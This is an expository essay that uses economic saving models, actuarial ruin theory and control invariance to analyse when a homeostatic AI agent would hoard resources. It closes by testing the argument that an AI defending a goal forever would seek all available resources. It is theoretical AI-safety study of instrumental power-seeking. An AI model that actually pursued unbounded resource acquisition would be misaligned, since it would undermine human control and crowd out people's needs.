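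A risk can similarly make a borrowing limit irrelevant. Carroll, Holm and Kimball (2020), in a later version of *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, give the example of a retired person with a guaranteed income who spends all their savings and would then like to borrow. If that person might one day have to pay for a nursing home, they may save so much for the fees that the ban on borrowing no longer affects them.

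This result is less reassuring about how much an agent will gather than it sounds, because only the agent's response to one particular risk shrinks. Carroll and Kimball point out that the new limit on borrowing still raises total saving. Likewise, the retired person with the nursing-home risk holds more than the one without it.

### Storing inside the regulated quantity and outside it

A homeostatic agent can develop a motive to save even if borrowing is allowed. It only needs a place to store resources where they don't count toward its target.

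Suppose that next period's supply will be 4 units above need or 4 below, with equal odds, and that the penalty is squared. The agent can prepare a reserve of x units. If the reserve has to sit inside the regulated quantity, like extra charge in the battery, it is there in both cases. The expected penalty is

½(4 − x)² + ½(4 + x)² = 16 + x²

and the best reserve is zero. Each unit helps in a shortage and does at least as much harm in a surplus.

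If the agent can store the reserve outside, in a tank, and draw on it only in a shortage, the harm disappears. Assume that it can also turn away surplus supply. The expected penalty is then ½(4 − x)². Without a reserve this is 8. One unit brings it down to 4.5, two to 2, three to 0.5 and four to zero. If storage costs 1 point per unit, the first three units are worth buying and the fourth is not. Calculus gives the same answer: the total, ½(4 − x)² + x, is lowest at x = 3. (If the agent cannot turn away the surplus, this adds 8 points whatever the size of the reserve, and the best reserve is still 3.)

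The agent, the penalty and the risk are the same in both cases. If the swings grow from 4 units to 40, the best inside reserve is still zero, but the best outside reserve rises from 3 to 39.

A penalty on having too much therefore limits the regulated quantity but not the stock that supplies it. The weather machine will never overcharge its battery, but at a charge of 50 its deviation is zero whether the tank holds 3 units or 3,000.

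Carroll and Kimball describe a closely related effect at the bliss point. If a consumer in the last period of life has more than the bliss point requires, they leave the excess unspent. Being able to do this puts a kink in the spending rule, which makes earlier saving sensitive to risk even if the consumer can borrow freely. If uncertainty continues, risk affects saving over a wider range of wealth the longer the consumer has left to live. Certainty equivalence therefore fails easily for an agent that can ignore a surplus.

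Trade is another way to move a surplus into a shortage. Ventura and Horioka consider a consumer with quadratic utility whose future income is 4 plus or minus some amount, say 2. A partner who is indifferent to risk will buy claims on the good outcome at a fair price. The consumer sells claims to 4 units in the good case, receives 2 units today and stores them. Next period the consumer has 4 units in either case. The consumer has therefore saved in response to pure risk, without being prudent.

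They conclude that prudence is neither necessary nor sufficient for saving more under risk once there are assets to trade. To show that it is not sufficient, they describe a prudent consumer who saves less as the risk grows. However, the asset in that example pays out in the bad case, so the consumer buys it as insurance and needs less savings. Both consumers end up with no risk, and whether their savings rise or fall depends on when the asset pays, not on the shape of their preferences. For the weather machine, a neighbour who takes spare power on sunny days and returns it during storms could replace some or all of the tank.

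### Four penalties compared

Comparing four agents that face the same risk of moving 4 units up or down shows how much the shape of the penalty matters. The first has the squared penalty just described. The second has a one-sided penalty, which squares shortfalls and ignores excess. The third has a band penalty, which ignores anything within 2 units of the set-point and squares any distance beyond those 2 units. The fourth cares only about survival and loses 100 points if it falls more than 3 units below the set-point.

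| Penalty | Best reserve inside, at a cost of 1 per unit | Best reserve outside, at a cost of 1 per unit | Smallest outside reserve that removes the penalty for shortage | Cost per unit above which the agent holds no outside reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| One-sided | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Flat within a band | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Death below a floor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

If the penalty applies only to shortages, it no longer matters whether the agent holds its reserve inside or outside the regulated quantity. The agent can keep the whole reserve inside, because no amount counts as too much. A designer who chooses this penalty, perhaps because excess seems harmless, gives up the one restraint that the squared penalty provides.

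The band reduces the demand for reserves, and removes it if the band is wider than any disturbance. But it also lets the agent keep a safety margin in the regulated quantity itself. Suppose the agent is at the lower edge of the band. Without risk, it has no reason to move. If shocks of 1 unit in either direction are possible, it gains by moving up 1 unit, provided the move takes little effort. Near the upper edge, the same risk gives it a reason to move down, and in the middle the two effects cancel.

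For the agent that cares only about survival, half a unit of reserve is worthless because a bad shock would still kill it, while one whole unit saves it an expected 50 points. It will therefore give up almost anything for the reserve it needs, but gathers no more than that. The possibility of large shocks can make it want a bigger reserve, even if they are rare. Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a 20-unit shortage, which the agent needs 17 units to survive. If it loses 1 point for each unit it stores, the extra 16 units are not worth holding when the penalty for death is 100 points, but they are when it is a million. The agent with a squared penalty and a tank stays at about 3 units.

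Many economic models use a smoother kind of floor, where the penalty grows without bound as consumption approaches zero. For example, a consumer with logarithmic utility who has 10 units now and will certainly receive 20 later does best to borrow 5 and consume 15 each time. If there is a 1% chance that the later income will be zero, any borrowing risks an infinite loss, and the consumer saves 0.19 units instead. At one chance in 10,000, the saving falls to 0.002 units. The infinite penalty ensures that the consumer always keeps some reserve, but the reserve can be tiny. Carroll and Kimball prove more generally that a consumer facing such a remote disaster behaves almost exactly like one who is forbidden to borrow.

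Consumers with penalties of this kind often spend a smaller share of each extra unit as they get richer, so they add more of any windfall to their reserves. *Conditional Impatience and Concavity of Consumption Functions* (Toda, 2026) identifies which preferences guarantee that this share never rises with wealth. If the discounted return on savings averages at most one, the guarantee holds exactly when the inverse of prudence is a concave function of consumption. If higher returns are possible, only a narrower standard family of preferences guarantees it. The theorem assumes prudence, so it doesn't cover the squared penalty. A reserve's long-run growth depends on these returns as well as on the penalty.

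### When the reserve itself is at risk

So far the agent has always been able to get back what it put into the tank. Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, contrasts a worker with an insecure job, who has good reason to save, with Alfred Marshall's example of a peasant whose savings a stronger neighbour may take. A risk to savings gives the peasant a reason to store more, to be safe from poverty, but also a reason to store less, because the peasant could then lose more.

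With a squared penalty, the risk of losing reserves leads the agent, on balance, to store less. Suppose a 4-unit shortage is certain and each unit stored again adds 1 to the penalty. If the tank is reliable, storing x units gives a total penalty of (4 − x)² + x, which is lowest at 3.5 units. Now suppose the tank delivers either twice what the agent put in or nothing, with equal odds. The average yield is unchanged, but the best amount to store falls to 1.75 units.

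A sufficiently prudent agent keeps a larger reserve when some of it might be lost. For a consumer who will live only on savings, Baiardi and colleagues give the condition as relative prudence above 2, where relative prudence is prudence multiplied by the level of consumption. If a neighbour might siphon off the fuel, a machine that met this condition would keep more of it, while one with a squared penalty would keep less.

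## Discounting, returns on savings and whether there is a final stock

Some stocks can grow, such as money in a bank or solar panels that power the making of more panels, while others, such as fuel in a tank, cannot. If a growing stock is large enough, its returns alone can cover whatever the agent lacks. The agent may be able to stop saving at that point, but it has a reason to keep saving until then.

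Economists study this with a model of a saver whose income is uncertain. Each period, the saver receives income y and consumes c, so a stock of S becomes R·S + y − c, where R is the growth factor on savings (1.02 at 2% interest). QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, an online lecture, gives the saver the utility −(c − b)², a squared penalty with the bliss point b as the set-point. Suppose that b, the agent's need, is 10 units a period, and that the agent can keep or throw away any surplus.

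Whether the agent gains by postponing consumption depends on the product γR, because a unit saved now becomes R units next period, each weighted by γ. An agent that expects to be equally well off in both periods does better to wait if γR is above 1 and to consume now if it is below 1. With γ = 0.99, γR is 1.01 for savings at 2% interest, 0.99 for fuel in a tank that doesn't leak, and 0.97 for fuel in a tank that leaks 2% a period, so the same agent can gain by waiting to spend its money but not by waiting to use its fuel.

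### Why a patient saver with unlimited wants never settles

Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, work out the long-run consumption of someone who always prefers more. If γR is above 1, consumption grows without bound with probability one, as long as the consumer has some income. If γR is exactly 1, the result depends on how predictable income is. When income is perfectly predictable, consumption never falls and generally levels off at a finite amount. When income is sufficiently random, consumption again grows without bound. Income is sufficiently random if, whatever has happened so far, the discounted total of future income always has at least some fixed positive chance of falling outside any given narrow range.

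The proof follows the value to the consumer of one more unit of savings, which we can call m.

1. The consumer could always keep the extra unit for another period. So m today is at least γR times the m that the consumer expects tomorrow. If it were less, the consumer would gain by saving more.
2. Multiply m in period t by (γR)^t and call the result M. Step 1 implies that the expected value of M never rises from one period to the next. M also can't be negative. Mathematicians call such a process a non-negative supermartingale. It is like the money of a gambler who never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games. A theorem by Doob shows that, with probability one, M settles down to some finite value.
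3. If γR is above 1, the multiplier (γR)^t grows without limit. At γR = 1.01 it is about 21,000 after 1,000 periods. M can stay finite only if m falls to zero.
4. If γR is 1, the multiplier is always 1, so m itself settles down. Suppose it settled above zero. Consumption would then settle too, while income kept fluctuating, and the savings would eventually drift off without limit. They can't drift down for ever, because the consumer has to pay its debts. If they drift up for ever, the consumer becomes so rich that m falls to zero after all. The only escape is a future income that the consumer can predict almost exactly.

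The value of an extra unit must therefore fall to zero. For a consumer with unlimited wants, this requires consumption to grow without limit. For a satiable agent, it happens at the bliss point, once the agent has enough savings to stay there, and the agent then has no reason to accumulate more.

Chamberlain and Wilson consider it misleading to attribute the growth to caution, although many savers do put more aside when the future is uncertain. They describe a consumer with quadratic utility and a finite horizon, whose income next period is this period's income times a random factor that averages 1. Because of certainty equivalence, the best plan is to consume all income as it arrives, and consumption shows no tendency to rise. They acknowledge that every explanation they found for the infinite case rests on the convergence theorem.

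*Consumption*, a textbook chapter by Violante, shows that the wealth of a satiable agent with quadratic utility follows a random walk with no drift if γR = 1, income varies independently around a fixed mean, and no borrowing limit interferes. If the agent can't borrow, its wealth can't fall below zero, but it doesn't stay at zero either, because a good period raises it again. The walk can end only when the agent has enough wealth to afford its bliss point forever, whatever its income.

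When γR is 1 and the consumer can live tolerably on current income alone, Chamberlain and Wilson find that savings almost always fall to their lower limit at least once before growing without end. Low savings early on are therefore weak evidence that an agent's savings will stay low.

### The stock that secures balance for ever

How much does a satiable agent need before it can stop? Suppose the worst possible income is 6. If that income arrives in every period, the agent is 4 units short each time. Its stock stays constant if the interest is also 4, and from then on it can consume 10 for ever. So

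secure stock = (need − worst income) / interest rate

If an agent needs 10 per period and its worst income is 6, it must cover a shortfall of up to 4 from its savings. Interest alone covers this shortfall if the stock is 4/0.02 = 200 at 2% interest per period, or 4/0.001 = 4,000 at 0.1%. If savings earn no return, no finite stock is enough forever, because a long enough run of bad periods would use it up. A stock of 400, for example, would last 100 periods at the worst income.

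| Interest per period | Stock that covers 100 worst periods | Stock that covers worst periods for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79 | 80 |
| 2% | 172 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 380 | 4,000 |
| None | 400 | no finite stock |

At the secure stock, the agent wants neither more consumption nor more savings, because another unit saved would never change what it consumes. Just below that stock, a long run of bad luck could still leave it short, so another unit has some value, however small. The agent therefore has a final stock, but at 0.1% interest that stock is 400 times what the agent consumes in a period. If saving takes effort, the agent may stop much earlier, because a smaller reserve can have only a tiny chance of running out.

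The secure stock depends on the worst possible income, not the average. Economists use the same calculation in reverse to find the most that a person can borrow and be certain of repaying. Violante explains that this "natural borrowing limit" is the present value of the worst possible income. Here it is 6/0.02 = 300, and an agent that owes this much can just pay the interest in the worst case if it consumes nothing. Consuming 10 units every period forever takes a stock of 500 at 2% interest, but the agent needs to own only 200 because its guaranteed income is worth the other 300. If each period carried a one in a million chance of zero income, the average would barely change, but the secure stock would rise from 200 to 500.

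A storage charge of 1% a period on everything the agent holds would lower the net return from 2% to 1%. At γ = 0.985, this reduces γR from just above 1 to just below it, so the agent has less reason to save. But it also doubles the secure stock, from 200 to 400. A designer who taxes reserves to keep them small may therefore make the agent save more slowly but stop at a larger stock.

### Impatient savers and modest targets

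When γR is below 1, the supermartingale argument no longer shows that the value of an extra unit falls to zero, because the shrinking multiplier (γR)^t can bring M to zero whatever happens to m. Under standard assumptions about risk aversion, rich savers then draw down their wealth. *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity (2018)* gives conditions under which this happens and concludes that such savers' wealth ends up behaving much like their income.

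An impatient saver may still want some reserve. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) describes two opposing motives, impatience and prudence. A saver with plenty has little to fear from a bad period and spends the stock down. As the stock shrinks, the saver becomes more anxious to protect what is left. The target, or "buffer stock", is the level at which the two motives balance. This saver, like the earlier one with logarithmic utility and a small chance of no income, never spends everything.

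Lecture notes by the economist George-Marios Angeletos allow a rough estimate of the target. Angeletos (2004), in *Self Insurance and Risk Taking*, approximates the expected growth of consumption as

(r − d)/a + (a/2)·(s/z)²

where r is the interest rate, d is the discount rate (1/γ − 1), a measures relative risk aversion, s is the standard deviation of income, and z is everything the saver has in hand, including this period's income. The first term is negative for an impatient saver. The second is the precautionary motive, which fades as z grows. The two cancel at z = a·s/√(2(d − r)). Suppose income is 6 or 14 with equal odds, so that s is 4, and take a = 2, interest of 2% and a discount rate of 4%. The target is 40, about 10 of which is the current period's income. At a discount rate of 2.02%, it is 400.

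The utility function in buffer-stock theory has no bliss point, so this saver would always enjoy consuming more. Yet at a discount rate of 4% it aims to hold far less than the 200 units that would make a satiable agent with the same worst income secure forever. An impatient saver with unlimited wants can therefore aim for a smaller stock than a patient saver whose wants are limited.

However, a buffer-stock target does not always limit the size of the stock. Carroll and Shanker measure the target relative to the saver's long-run income, so a saver who stays at the target accumulates more as income grows. Such a target can exist even when γR is above 1, provided that income grows fast enough. For example, if γR is 1.01, relative risk aversion is 2 and income grows by 2% a period, then without uncertainty the saver would want consumption to grow by only about 0.5% a period. That is slower than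 income growth, which is roughly what a target requires.

### How an impatient agent can still reach bliss

Impatience doesn't always keep savings small. Schechtman and Escudero (1977), in *Some results on “an income fluctuation problem”*, give an example with γR below 1 in which the stock goes to infinity with probability one. Chamberlain and Wilson cite it as a case where income is drawn independently from the same distribution each period and consumption converges to bliss despite impatience. They add that Schechtman and Escudero give a condition on the utility function that rules this out.

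The condition concerns how a saver's attitude to risk changes with wealth. In Violante's version of the argument, savings stay bounded if γR is below 1 and the saver's aversion to a gamble of fixed size falls towards zero as consumption grows. A rich saver then hardly cares about income risk, so impatience outweighs it. If that aversion never falls, enough risk can outweigh impatience. Angeletos uses exponential utility, where aversion to a fixed gamble is the same at all wealth levels. With 2% interest, γR = 0.999 and an absolute risk aversion of 1, consumption tends to rise over time if the standard deviation of income is above about 2.3 units, and to fall if it is below.

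A squared penalty doesn't meet Violante's condition either. The agent's aversion to a gamble of fixed size is one divided by the distance to the bliss point, so it rises from 1 at a distance of 1 unit to 10 at a distance of 0.1. We therefore can't use the usual proof to show that an impatient homeostatic agent will stay well below its secure stock. This doesn't make the stock go to infinity, because a satiable agent gains nothing from savings above the secure level.

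A satiable agent can reach its secure stock with hardly any concern for the future. Suppose again that income is 6 or 14 with equal odds, at 2% interest. In a good period, the agent has at least 4 units that it can't use. If it keeps them, it adds at least 4 to its stock in every good period and takes out at most 4 in a bad one, so with interest the stock tends to grow. Even if the agent never cuts its consumption to save, it reaches 200 after about 150 periods on average. Any agent with a discount factor above zero has some reason to keep the surplus, since doing so requires no sacrifice. An agent that also saves deliberately reaches 200 at least as fast.

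The satiable agent accumulates that surplus because it has no other use for it, whereas a consumer with unlimited wants would have spent some of it. Lower income affects this accumulation more than heavier discounting does. If the good income were 11 instead of 14, average income would fall short of the agent's need, and an agent that never cut its consumption would hardly ever build up a large stock.

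### Less risk near the bliss point

So far the agent has had only one way to invest. Cochrane (2012), in *Long-Run Mean-Variance Analysis in a Diffusion Environment*, studies an investor with quadratic utility and no outside income who can divide wealth between a safe asset and risky ones. The investor's wealth never rises above the amount that would fund bliss-point consumption forever from the safe asset, which is the same as the secure stock when the worst outside income is zero. With a bliss point of 10 and a safe rate of 5%, that ceiling is 200.

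The investor also takes less risk as wealth approaches the ceiling. In Cochrane's model, the amount in risky assets is proportional to the gap between wealth and the ceiling. If a single risky asset beats the safe one by 4 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the amount invested in it equals the gap. For a ceiling of 200, the investor puts 100 into the risky asset at a wealth of 100, 50 at 150 and 10 at 190. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the gap typically halves about every 12 years, so wealth gets close to the ceiling without reaching it.

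This is the most reassuring result for homeostatic agents, because it concerns what the agent does as well as how much it holds. A satiable investor close to its goal has little to gain from a gamble and much to lose. Far below the goal, the same investor gambles heavily, and Cochrane's model puts no lower limit on wealth. With some reasonable figures, the formulas break down. An impatient investor can then support present consumption with double-or-nothing bets, and in the very rare case that the bets never recover, the investor faces an enormous burst of negative consumption. In the example, reducing the safe rate from 5% to 2% is enough to cause this breakdown. A battery can't go below empty, so the weather machine could not copy that plan exactly, but it could make a similar trade by accepting a small chance of a very bad miss in return for better balance now.

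The ceiling stays fixed only if the bliss point does. Cochrane notes that a bliss point that rises over time would allow wealth to grow, and that habits or durable goods can have this effect. If an agent needs 10 a period, has a worst income of 6 and earns 2% interest on its savings, the secure stock is 200 when the need is constant and 700 when the need grows by 1% a period. If the need grows by 2% a period, as fast as the savings, no finite stock is enough.

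### When the agent can change its income or its returns

All these results treat income and the available returns as given. A capable agent may be able to change both.

Letting consumers choose their income can keep their wealth from growing without end. Marcet, Obiols-Homs and Weil (2007), in *Incomplete markets, labor supply and capital accumulation*, model a consumer who decides how much to work but may be unable to work in any given period. The consumer always wants more consumption but also values leisure. At γR = 1, where a consumer with a fixed random income would accumulate without end, this consumer's wealth rises to a finite level and stops. That level is a constant amount of consumption divided by the interest rate, the same form as the secure stock. The consumer then stops working and, because only labor income was risky, has no remaining risk to save against. Zhu (2020), in *Existence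 of Stationary Equilibrium in an Incomplete‐Market Model with Endogenous Labor Supply*, extends this to more general preferences and finds that at γR = 1 wealth goes either to infinity or to a finite level at which work stops.

This result depends on the value of leisure. A machine that doesn't find effort unpleasant and has nothing better to do has no comparable reason to stop earning. It may also be able to raise its worst income instead of saving against it. Permanently raising the worst income by one unit lowers the secure stock by one divided by the interest rate, which is 50 units at 2% and 1,000 at 0.1%. So an agent has much more to gain from controlling its supply when savings earn little.

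A designer cannot fix γR by choosing γ, because R depends on which investments the agent finds. An agent with γ = 0.97 is impatient when its savings earn 2%, since γR is 0.99. If it finds an investment that earns 4%, γR rises to 1.01. Chamberlain and Wilson extend their theorem to consumers who choose among several risky assets. Consumption still grows without bound if some available investment plan, without short sales, has returns that outpace discounting in the long run, whether or not the consumer follows that plan. To judge whether an agent is patient, we therefore have to look for the best return within its reach, not the return on its current holdings.

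Random returns make a suitable asset harder to find, because the theorem requires the average logarithm of γR to be above zero, and an average γR above one does not guarantee that. Suppose savings either grow by 50% or shrink by 40%, with equal odds. The average growth is 5% a period, but one gain and one loss together turn 100 units into 90. Even an agent with γ close to 1 would not meet the theorem's condition with that asset alone, although it might if it also held a safer one.

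Returns may also fall as agents save more. Violante explains that in an economy with many savers of this type, the interest rate settles below the discount rate, because otherwise they would all try to accumulate without limit. So market competition can keep γR below 1, but it offers less protection against an agent that makes its own equipment and doesn't depend on the market rate. Falling returns also increase the stock a satiable agent needs to be secure. If its own saving drove the interest rate from 2% down to 0.1%, an agent aiming for 200 units would need 4,000.

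## Disturbances, horizon and the size of a sufficient reserve

The secure stock covers the worst possible income in every period, so the possibility of one very unlikely disaster can more than double it. An agent that accepts a small chance of running out can stop accumulating earlier. How much earlier depends on the disturbances it faces and on its horizon, the number of future steps that count in its objective.

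Insurers have the same problem, because they must hold enough capital to pay claims of unpredictable size. Actuaries call it ruin when a reserve runs out. *M8 Ruin Models* (Chen, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, mentions that regulators may require insurers to stay solvent over a period with a probability of, say, 99%. A 1% chance of ruin is therefore a reasonable starting point, and we compare it with a chance of one in a million. We assume that the reserve neither grows nor shrinks on its own, like fuel in a sealed tank.

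### Disturbances with a known limit

Suppose that storms never last longer than four hours, that the weather machine uses at most 20 units of fuel in each, and that it can collect 2 units an hour between storms. If at least ten hours of sun always follow a storm, a 20-unit tank is enough indefinitely, because it is full again before the next storm. If only eight hours of sun are certain, the machine can lose a net 4 units per storm, and no tank is large enough to last indefinitely. In the worst case, a tank of 100 units lasts through 21 storms and a tank of 1,000 through 246.

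Control theorists study such cases by looking for a region the agent never has to leave. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) defines a controlled invariant as a set of states in which some controller can keep the system forever if it starts there. The set is robust if this holds under any disturbance within set limits. Joining two such sets gives another, so there is always a single largest one. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys the use of invariant sets in engineering.

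Viability theory, developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, addresses the same question for economies and living things. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of starting states from which at least one path stays within the limits forever. *Set-Valued Analysis, Viability Theory and Partial Differential Inclusions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1992) introduces the subject with one consumer and one commodity, whose amount must stay between zero and a fixed ceiling.

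The safe region can be found by elimination. The first round removes every allowed state from which the worst disturbance would force the agent out of bounds in one step, whatever the agent did. Each later round removes the states from which the agent could be forced out of the set that remains. Suppose an agent must keep a temperature within 20 degrees of its set-point. Any gap grows by 10% an hour if left alone. The agent can correct by up to 5 degrees an hour, and the weather can add up to 4. After an hour, a gap of 20 could become 22 − 5 + 4 = 21, which is out of bounds. The first round reduces the largest safe gap to 19.1 degrees, the second reduces it to 18.3, and further rounds bring it down towards 10. From any gap of up to 10 degrees, the agent can stay in bounds forever.

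An agent inside this region whose only objective is to stay in bounds gains nothing from a stronger heater or more fuel than its corrections require. It must still keep correcting, because being in the region means only that a safe course exists. An agent that minimises its squared deviation would still benefit from a stronger heater, since a deviation of 2 degrees is better for it than one of 9.

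Some disturbances leave no safe region. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) derive conditions for this in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, and the conditions depend on how a gap changes when nobody corrects it.

- If the gap stays as it is, like the level of fuel in a sealed tank, there is no safe region once the largest disturbance exceeds the largest correction. Allowing a wider range only postpones the exit.
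- If the gap grows by 10% a step, the largest correction must be at least 1.1 times the largest disturbance. Again, a wider range doesn't help.
- If the gap shrinks by itself, a wider range does help. With a gap that shrinks by 10% a step and corrections of up to 5, an agent allowed to stray 10 units can withstand disturbances of up to 6. If it may stray 20 units, it can withstand 7.

For an agent that depends on a reserve, the strength of its corrections therefore matters more than the size of the reserve. If the agent can replace whatever the worst disturbance takes, a finite reserve will last indefinitely.

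### Random shocks with no surplus

Now suppose that income matches need on average, but differs from it in each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. If these shocks are independent, good and bad ones partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their total after n steps is σ√n. For normally distributed shocks, the total falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1% of the time. The reserve that leaves a 1% chance of a shortfall at the end is therefore

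u = 2.33·σ·√n

With σ = 1, the required reserve is about 23 units for 100 steps and 233 for 10,000. A horizon a hundred times longer requires only ten times the reserve. For comparison, if every shock were a gain or loss of exactly 1 unit, an agent would need 10,000 units to survive the worst case over 10,000 steps.

An agent needs a slightly larger reserve to avoid running out at any point than to avoid a shortfall only at the end. To keep the chance of running out at any time below 1%, it needs about 26 units for 100 steps and 258 for 10,000. A reserve of 475 units reduces the chance of a shortfall at the end of 10,000 steps to one in a million, so roughly doubling the reserve makes a shortfall 10,000 times less likely. But no finite reserve lasts forever, because a random walk with no upward drift eventually falls by any given amount.

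Shocks that come in runs cancel each other out less. If every spell of good or bad weather lasted ten steps, the reserve would have to be about three times as large (74 units instead of 23 for 100 steps).

### Random shocks with a small surplus

An agent whose income slightly exceeds its need on average is in a much better position. The standard theory comes from the Swedish actuaries Filip Lundberg, who published the first version in 1903, and Harald Cramér. In their model, an insurer starts with a reserve u, receives premiums at a steady rate and pays claims at random times. The chance that it is ever ruined, ψ(u), satisfies

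ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

where R, the adjustment coefficient, depends on the surplus and on the size of the claims. The proof follows the quantity e^(−R × stock), which rises as the stock falls.

1. Choose R so that this quantity neither rises nor falls on average from one step to the next. For normal shocks, R is twice the average surplus divided by the variance. With a surplus of 0.05 a step and σ = 1, it is 0.1.
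2. At the start, the quantity equals e^(−Ru).
3. At ruin, the stock is zero or less, so the quantity is at least 1.
4. If ruin had a probability above e^(−Ru), the quantity would have to rise on average, which contradicts step 1.

A reserve of 46 units therefore keeps the chance of ever running out below 1%. Every further 23 units makes running out ten times less likely, so 138 units keep the chance below one in a million. Without the surplus, an agent would need more than 2,300 units to keep the chance of a shortfall after just a million steps at 1%.

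The surplus is so effective because it accumulates in proportion to time, while the typical size of the random swings grows only with the square root of time. After 100 steps, the agent has gained 5 units on average, against a typical swing of 10. After 400 steps both are 20, and after 10,000 steps the average gain is 500 and the typical swing only 100. With a reserve of 46 units, about two thirds of the risk of running out falls in the first 1,000 steps and more than 90% in the first 2,000, because the reserve has to last only until the surplus has built up a larger stock.

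Since R is proportional to the surplus, doubling the surplus halves the required reserve. *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities* (2018) describes the reverse calculation, which finds the income needed for a given reserve and tolerated chance of ruin. An agent that starts with 20 units and tolerates a 1% chance of ruin needs R = 0.23, or a surplus of 0.115 per step. If the owner restricts the weather machine's starting stock, the machine may therefore look for more solar panels.

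The size of individual shocks also matters. Chen shows that if premiums exceed expected claims by a fixed percentage, R doesn't depend on how often claims arrive but falls as claims get larger. One loss of 20 units removes as much as twenty losses of 1 unit, yet an agent facing the large losses needs twenty times the reserve for the same bound.

Lundberg's bound on the chance of ever running out also assumes that the agent keeps whatever it doesn't need, so its stock grows without limit even though it never tries to accumulate. If the agent has to turn away surplus whenever its tank is full, a long enough run of bad luck will eventually empty the tank. With the same small surplus and the same shocks, a tank that holds 46 units runs dry after about 19,000 steps on average, and one that holds 138 runs dry after about 200 million. To keep the chance of running dry at 1%, the tank must hold about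 131 units for a million steps and about 200 for a billion, so 69 more units of storage extend the agent's horizon a thousandfold.

### Rare, very large shocks

Lundberg's bound fails for risks that insurers call heavy-tailed, where very large shocks are not rare enough for any positive R to satisfy step 1. According to *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema* (2025), one exceptionally large claim may account for most of the total loss in catastrophe and liability insurance.

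Suppose a shock arrives once in 100 steps on average, and the chance that it takes more than z units is (10/z)², for any z above 10. A quarter of shocks then take more than 20 units, 1% take more than 100, and one in 10,000 takes more than 1,000. The average loss per shock is 20 units, so the agent loses an average of 0.2 units a step. If its income exceeds its ordinary needs by 0.25 units a step, its surplus is 0.05, as before.

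*Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the standard approximation for large reserves:

ψ(u) ≈ λ/(c − λμ) × ∫ᵤ^∞ P(shock > z) dz

Here λ is the rate at which shocks arrive, μ is their average size, and c is the income available to cover them. The fraction is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 and the integral is 100/u, so the chance of ruin is about 20/u. The agent needs a reserve of roughly 2,000 units to keep the chance of ever running out to 1%, and 20 million units to keep it to one in a million.

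Adding up the chances that a single shock ruins the agent gives the same answer. After n steps, the agent's stock is about u + 0.05n. The chance that a shock arrives in that step and exceeds the stock is 0.01 × 100/(u + 0.05n)², which sums to 20/u over all future steps. One of these large shocks is enough to ruin the agent, and doubling the reserve only halves the chance of that happening. With ordinary shocks, ruin takes a long run of bad luck, and each extra unit of reserve means the run has to be even worse.

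| Disturbance | Reserve for a 1% chance | Reserve for one in a million | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 units, always replaced before the next | 20 | 20 | forever |
| Random, no surplus | 233 | 475 | shortfall after 10,000 steps |
| Random, surplus of 0.05 | 46 | 138 | forever |
| Rare and heavy-tailed, surplus of 0.05 | about 2,000 | about 20 million | forever |

The reserve needed depends heavily on how quickly shocks become rarer as they get larger. If the chance of a shock above z fell with the cube of z instead of the square, a reserve ten times as large would cut the chance of ruin to a hundredth rather than a tenth. An agent that faces several kinds of shock has to prepare for the worst of them. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026), which concerns insurance claims over a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, includes a case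 with two kinds of heavy-tailed claim. In that case, the heavier tail alone determines how fast the chance of ruin falls when reserves are large.

An agent needs a much smaller reserve if it knows that shocks have a maximum size. If no shock in the example can remove more than 1,000 units, a lower limit on R in Chen implies that about 62,000 units, instead of 20 million, are enough to keep the chance of running out to one in a million. However, the agent may not learn of such a limit from experience. In 1,000 steps it sees about ten shocks, and the odds are about nine to one that none of them removes more than 100 units. The size of the reserve it seeks then depends mostly on what it assumes about events it has never seen.

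### Does defending something forever take everything?

We can use these calculations to test the claim in *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI with one thing to defend forever would want all available resources, for instance to keep out distant aliens.

An endless horizon alone doesn't justify gathering resources without limit. If the agent can always replace what the worst disturbance takes before the next one arrives, a finite reserve protects it forever and more would add nothing. With ordinary random shocks and a small surplus, more always helps, but after a few hundred units it helps so little that almost any drawback would outweigh it. The argument for gathering without limit works only if the agent faces a threat with no known upper limit. Unlike most weather, aliens of unknown strength are such a threat, because even a very large defence against them might be too small.

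A penalty for holding reserves makes the best reserve finite even then, but not necessarily small. Suppose the agent loses 1 million points if it is ruined and 0.01 points for each unit of reserve it holds. With the surplus of 0.05, the best reserve is about 161 units under ordinary shocks and about 45,000 under the heavy-tailed shocks. If ruin loses the agent 100 million points instead, the best reserve rises to 207 units under ordinary shocks and about 450,000 under heavy-tailed ones. An agent facing heavy-tailed threats can therefore want more resources than exist, and so in practice want all of them, if its stakes are very high and its holding penalty is very low.

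Upkeep also limits the size of a reserve. If each unit takes 0.001 units a step to maintain, a stock of 50 uses up the whole surplus of 0.05, and the agent can't sustain a larger one without more income.

Discounting can make distant threats almost irrelevant to an agent's decisions today. With a discount factor of 0.9999 a year, a loss a million years away has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so preventing even the loss of everything the agent cares about would hardly justify building a fence now. At 0.999999 a year, the weight is 0.37. The argument about aliens therefore requires an agent that barely discounts. A more impatient agent could still build the same defences later, when the threat is closer, and would have a reason to start early only if the materials might be gone by then.

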